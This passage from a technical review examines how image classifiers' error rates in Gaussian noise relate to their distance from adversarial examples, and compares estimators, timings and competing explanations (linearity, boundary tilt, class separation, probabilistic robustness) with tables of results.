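The MMSE estimator usually predicts the error rate better, but this can make it worse at estimating the adversarial distance. In the earlier example, the boundary is 0.2 from the image and bends away with a curvature of 0.01 in all 3,071 sideways directions. At σ = 0.1, the Taylor estimator gives the correct distance, 0.2, but predicts an error rate of 2.3%. The MMSE estimator includes the average effect of the curvature, so it correctly predicts a rate of 0.02% but gives a distance of 0.35, as the linear estimate does.

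Han and colleagues also give bounds on both estimators' errors for quadratic boundaries, where gᵢ(x) = xᵀAx + u·x + c. For two classes, they state that the Taylor estimator's error rate is wrong by at most

0.4 × s × λ_max / ‖u‖,

where s is the total length of the noise and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of A, a measure of the sharpest bend. The bound for the MMSE estimator replaces λ_max with the difference between the largest and the average eigenvalue. It is zero when the boundary bends equally in every direction, which fits the example.

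The Taylor bound fails in the same example, where it allows an error of at most 1.1 percentage points but the actual error is 2.25. The proof measures distances along the normal in units of the noise's total length, but the noise's spread in that direction is smaller by a factor of √n. Correcting this multiplies the bound by about 55, to 61 percentage points, which is valid but gives very little information.

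### How well the estimators work, and how fast

The predictions become less accurate as σ grows, but more slowly for some networks than others. Han and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the length of the gradient, which makes the output change more slowly as the image changes. Stronger penalties widened the range of noise levels over which the MMSE estimator worked well. At the strongest setting, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 85%.

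They explain this by noting that robust training makes networks closer to linear. That is plausible, but these networks also make fewer errors at a given noise level, which alone would reduce the prediction's absolute error.

The speed advantage depends heavily on the hardware. The table shows how long each method took for 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 at σ = 0.1. "Batched" means the computer processed many inputs at once.

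| Method | GPU, one at a time | GPU, batched | CPU, batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors in 10,000 copies | 19 min 56 s | 35 s | 74 min 38 s |
| Counting errors in 1,000 copies | 2 min | 4 s | 7 min 22 s |
| Taylor estimator | 2 s | under 1 s | 7 s |
| MMSE estimator, 5 draws | 6 s | 2 s | 31 s |

The comparison of 20 minutes with 2 or 6 seconds comes from running noisy copies one at a time, which is unnecessary with a GPU. Running them in batches cuts the 20 minutes to 35 seconds. For the linear estimate, 1,000 copies give a standard error of 5% if the error rate is near 1%, and they take 4 seconds for all 50 images. Without a GPU, the gradient methods remain much faster. The timings for the MMSE estimator use 5 draws of noise, which Han and colleagues found sufficient, although their accuracy tests used 500.

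Newer work on smoothed classifiers also replaces noisy runs with a linear approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* linearises all but the last layer of the network, calculates how noise would spread through it and samples from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. It reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, its confidence bound is computed from samples of the approximate distribution, so the bound doesn't by itself account for errors in the approximation. Counting real noisy copies avoids this problem but takes thousands of runs per image, which is still the main computational burden that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* set out to reduce in November 2026.

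### Noise or a direct attack?

A single attack doesn't take much more compute than a noise test. Han and colleagues estimate that computing a gradient takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary run. Each PGD step needs both, so 200 steps take about as much compute as classifying 600 noisy copies. The total rises when a careful evaluation adds random restarts and several kinds of attack.

These extra attacks are often necessary. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes an attack on ReLU networks that doesn't need the gradient of the loss and searches the network's linear regions one after another. In most cases, the attack did at least as well as the best of PGD, DeepFool and another standard attack, and its results showed that each of the three can sometimes badly overestimate robustness.

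An attack is better than the linear estimate when someone may be choosing inputs to cause errors, because only the attack proves an upper limit on the adversarial distance. Webb and colleagues concede that their method is also less suitable in that situation, since it can miss the nearest error if such errors are rare enough.

Counting errors in noise is better when the inputs vary by chance, as with a camera in poor light, or when the network's answers are available but its gradients are not. It also shows which images are fragile. Han and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with low predicted robustness to noise tended to have neutral colours and an object that blended into the background. A small network learned to tell the most robust images from the least robust with 92% accuracy, compared with 58% when the researchers sorted the images by the original network's confidence instead.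 Each accuracy was measured on only about 50 test images.

The linear estimate also gives a sensible first budget for PGD. If PGD finds adversarial examples only at several times that distance, it is worth running a stronger attack before concluding that the network is robust.

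## Does the match explain why adversarial examples exist?

Attacks on networks find errors at roughly the distances from the image expected for a linear classifier with the same error rates in Gaussian noise. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a fairly flat decision boundary passing close to the image is enough to explain adversarial examples, without assuming that the boundary has "strange properties".

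The rough match between noise errors and attack distances counts against an early explanation of adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to these examples in 2013, suggested that they lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) recounts that Szegedy's group compared them to the rational numbers. There are rational numbers as close as you like to any number, but a number drawn at random is almost never rational. If they were right, noise would almost never hit a pocket, and the match would be a coincidence.

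### What the argument leaves open

The argument explains why networks that make errors in Gaussian noise also have errors close to the clean image, but not why they make errors in noise. People easily recognise most photographs with noise of σ = 0.1. By the same formula, a network that did equally well would have errors farther from the clean image.

For a linear classifier, you can calculate the adversarial distance from the noise error rate, or the error rate from the distance, but neither calculation explains why the boundary is where it is. Similarly, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height.

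The argument still narrows the range of possible explanations. If the two kinds of error have the same source, a theory of adversarial examples should also predict errors in noise.

There seems to be no detailed published rebuttal of the 2019 argument. Most competing accounts are about why the boundary is close, so they and the argument could both be true.

### Linearity as the cause

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the most damaging direction changes the weighted sum by εmn. When n is large, this change can be large even if ε is too small to see. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the same attack should work on them.

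"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, calculated as if the network were linear. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, it caused errors on 89.4% of MNIST digits in a network built from maxout units, which are piecewise linear. Training on random changes of plus or minus 0.25 per pixel only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, while training on images produced by the attack reduced it to 17.9%.

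The linear formula explains why noise training fails. If the boundary is flat, a digit needs to be only about 0.58 away from it for the network to classify 99% of the digit's copies correctly in that noise. But the attack can move the digit as much as 7 straight toward the boundary.

Two later studies question the role of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the output of networks along straight lines through image space. The output was far from linear even near an image, and it was less linear in the attack's direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

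It does refute a strict version, in which the image and its adversarial example lie in one perfectly linear region. But a path with many small changes of slope can still be nearly straight. The noise argument also requires only that the error set resemble a half-space at the scale of the noise, which is a weaker condition than a linear output and depends mostly on random directions.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to weaken linearity by training MNIST networks with increasing penalties on large weights. Under attack, the networks' confidence differed clearly, but their accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so the researchers could not conclude that linearity caused the loss of accuracy.

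This test provides little evidence about the boundary, because shrinking a classifier's weights doesn't make the classifier less linear. Dividing every weight and the constant in a linear classifier by ten would produce the observed pattern, because it lowers the classifier's confidence without moving its boundary.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin object that Goodfellow and colleagues considered only how adding coordinates increases the effect of the perturbation. Adding coordinates also increases the total that the perturbation has to overcome. If both grow in proportion to n, high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile.

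They tested this with linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels multiplied the number of coordinates by 51. The perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of digits grew from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel stayed about the same, and the attack was equally visible at both sizes.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the noise argument, because the noise error rate already depends on the distance to the boundary. If a small digit has an error rate of 1%, moving the boundary 6.7 times farther away cuts the rate at the same σ to about 10⁻⁵⁵, so the formula predicts no nearby errors for the enlarged digit. High dimension makes the nearest error much closer than a typical noisy copy only if the network still makes errors at that noise level.

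Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to give the static no weight and to weight every pixel in the right half equally. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, a change of length 35, and beyond that point the picture actually looks more like the other class.

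This is a clear counterexample to the claim that linear behaviour is sufficient, but not to the noise argument. Even at σ = 1, where the noise is as strong as the difference between black and white, the boundary is 35 standard deviations away and errors practically never occur.

The problem is also unusual because the learned boundary coincides with the true one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a more general condition for linear classifiers. An attacker can cross the learned boundary without crossing the true one if the image is closer to the learned boundary. When the two boundaries point in very different directions, this can be possible even if the learned boundary is farther away.

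### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the classes well along the directions in which images vary, yet tilt toward the data along a direction in which they hardly vary. Clean images give almost no evidence of this tilt because they differ so little in that direction, but an attacker can change an image in that direction.

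In their example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary more than six times closer to a typical point.

Tilting also increases errors in noise, because Gaussian noise is as strong in the quiet direction as in any other. A point with a 1% error rate in noise before the tilt has a rate of about 36% afterwards. The tilt therefore gives a reason why a classifier that does well on clean images might do badly in noise, which is part of what the 2019 argument lacks. Gilmer and colleagues could accept this explanation without changing their conclusion, since a tilted boundary is still flat.

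In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, weak regularization let linear classifiers overfit the training data by tilting their boundaries, and strong regularization prevented this. It is less certain that the same thing happens in deep networks, because Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only flat boundaries. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. That would fit its finding that adversarial examples for networks trained this way stay closer to the natural images.

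Another explanation, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that networks learn many patterns in photographs that are useful for classification but easy to disturb. As Li and colleagues note, a classifier trained only on adversarial examples can still learn to tell the categories apart, so the perturbations must carry some real information. Noise could also obscure faint patterns, which would explain errors on both noisy images and adversarial examples. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that overfitting, concentration of measure and high dimension can also cause vulnerability.

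### When the classes themselves are close

Tilt isn't necessary for close errors. Suppose that a flat boundary passes midway between the averages of two classes and classifies every image correctly. The average adversarial distance is then

½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos(tilt),

where the tilt is the angle between the boundary's normal and the line joining the averages. The distance can be small because the tilt is large or because the averages are close.

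In the 50 by 50 pictures of vertical and horizontal lines, the class averages are close together. The classifier that adds up the pixels has no tilt, but its errors are only 0.1 away because the averages are 0.2 apart. Fawzi and colleagues proved that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust on this task. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, and in their four-pixel example, fooling it took a clearly visible change.

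They concluded that classifiers are vulnerable when they are too inflexible for the task, which is nearly the opposite of the theory that networks are too nonlinear. But deep networks are extremely flexible and are still vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that such networks can represent robust classifiers, but ordinary training doesn't require robustness.

*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) calculates how far apart two classes have to be when each is a Gaussian cloud with the same standard deviation in every coordinate. If each class average is three standard deviations from the midpoint, the best linear classifier misclassifies about 0.1% of the data. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical point is about 55 standard deviations from its own class average. To keep the same error rate under perturbations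 a tenth of that length, the classifier needs class averages about 8.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. The separation needed for this kind of robustness grows with √n, where n is the number of coordinates, while the separation needed for accuracy alone stays fixed.

Shi and Ding think the usual definition of an adversarial example is too broad. In one of their examples, only the central cell of a 19 by 19 picture carries information about the class. An attacker who repaints that cell changes the correct answer, so a classifier's answer should change too. They therefore set a separate limit on changes to the true signal. Under this definition, robust linear classifiers exist whenever accurate ones do, but a standard training method didn't find them. It gave weight to irrelevant cells, which is again a form of tilt.

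### Are networks that fail in noise insecure?

Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that networks won't be secure against chosen inputs until they are perfectly robust to random corruptions. If an attacker is allowed to submit noisy pictures, this follows whatever the shape of the decision boundary. At an error rate of 1%, an attacker who knows nothing about the network needs about 100 random tries on average to find an error.

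However, even an ideal classifier would have an error rate slightly above zero in Gaussian noise. The noise has a tiny chance of producing any picture, including a good picture of another class, and the clean image's label counts as correct for every noisy copy.

To be useful, the claim must connect a particular error rate with a particular distance. For clean images, this requires a nearly flat boundary. Without one, the conclusion can fail, as in the examples of the ball of correct answers and the adversarially trained MNIST network.

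Errors in Gaussian noise are a good reason to suspect that an ordinary image network has close adversarial examples, but they don't prove it. The isoperimetric inequality proves it for starting images that are already noisy.

### Tolerating most perturbations

Security requires a network to withstand every allowed perturbation, but for many applications nearly all is enough. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues call a classifier probabilistically robust at an image if at most a chosen share ρ of random perturbations cause an error. This limits the noise error rate, although they draw perturbations uniformly from a ball or a box rather than from a Gaussian.

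They studied the same model of two Gaussian clouds, with perturbations from a ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier's failure rate exceeds the lowest possible clean error rate by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any ρ above zero. The gap doesn't shrink when ρ = 0, where the classifier must withstand every perturbation.

The reason is the √n gap between random and chosen perturbations. The table shows its effect for two equally common classes whose averages are three spreads from the boundary, with ε equal to two spreads.

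| Coordinates | Wrong without perturbation | Wrong for more than 1% of perturbations | Wrong for at least one perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13% | 0.55% | 15.9% |
| 3,072 | 0.13% | 0.18% | 15.9% |
| 150,528 | 0.13% | 0.14% | 15.9% |

When the classes are equally common, the formulas from Robey and colleagues give the same best classifier for all three columns, so robustness does not require giving up clean accuracy. The gap is the share of points that lie too close to the boundary, although Robey and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

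The result also depends on keeping ε fixed as n grows. The length of Gaussian noise at a fixed σ grows in proportion to √n, which exactly cancels the advantage, so the theorem doesn't make errors in Gaussian noise any easier to remove.

Robey and colleagues motivate their method with the idea that small, rare regions cause most adversarial examples. Their theorem doesn't depend on such regions, since a linear classifier's errors fill a half-space.

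They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The third column gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Withstands 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
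| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method gave the best results in random noise with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it did not protect against attack. The linear formula predicts this kind of contrast. If the boundary is flat, an input needs to be only about 0.04 away from it to withstand 99% of these random perturbations, but may need to be around 1.4 away, more than thirty times as far, to withstand the attack.
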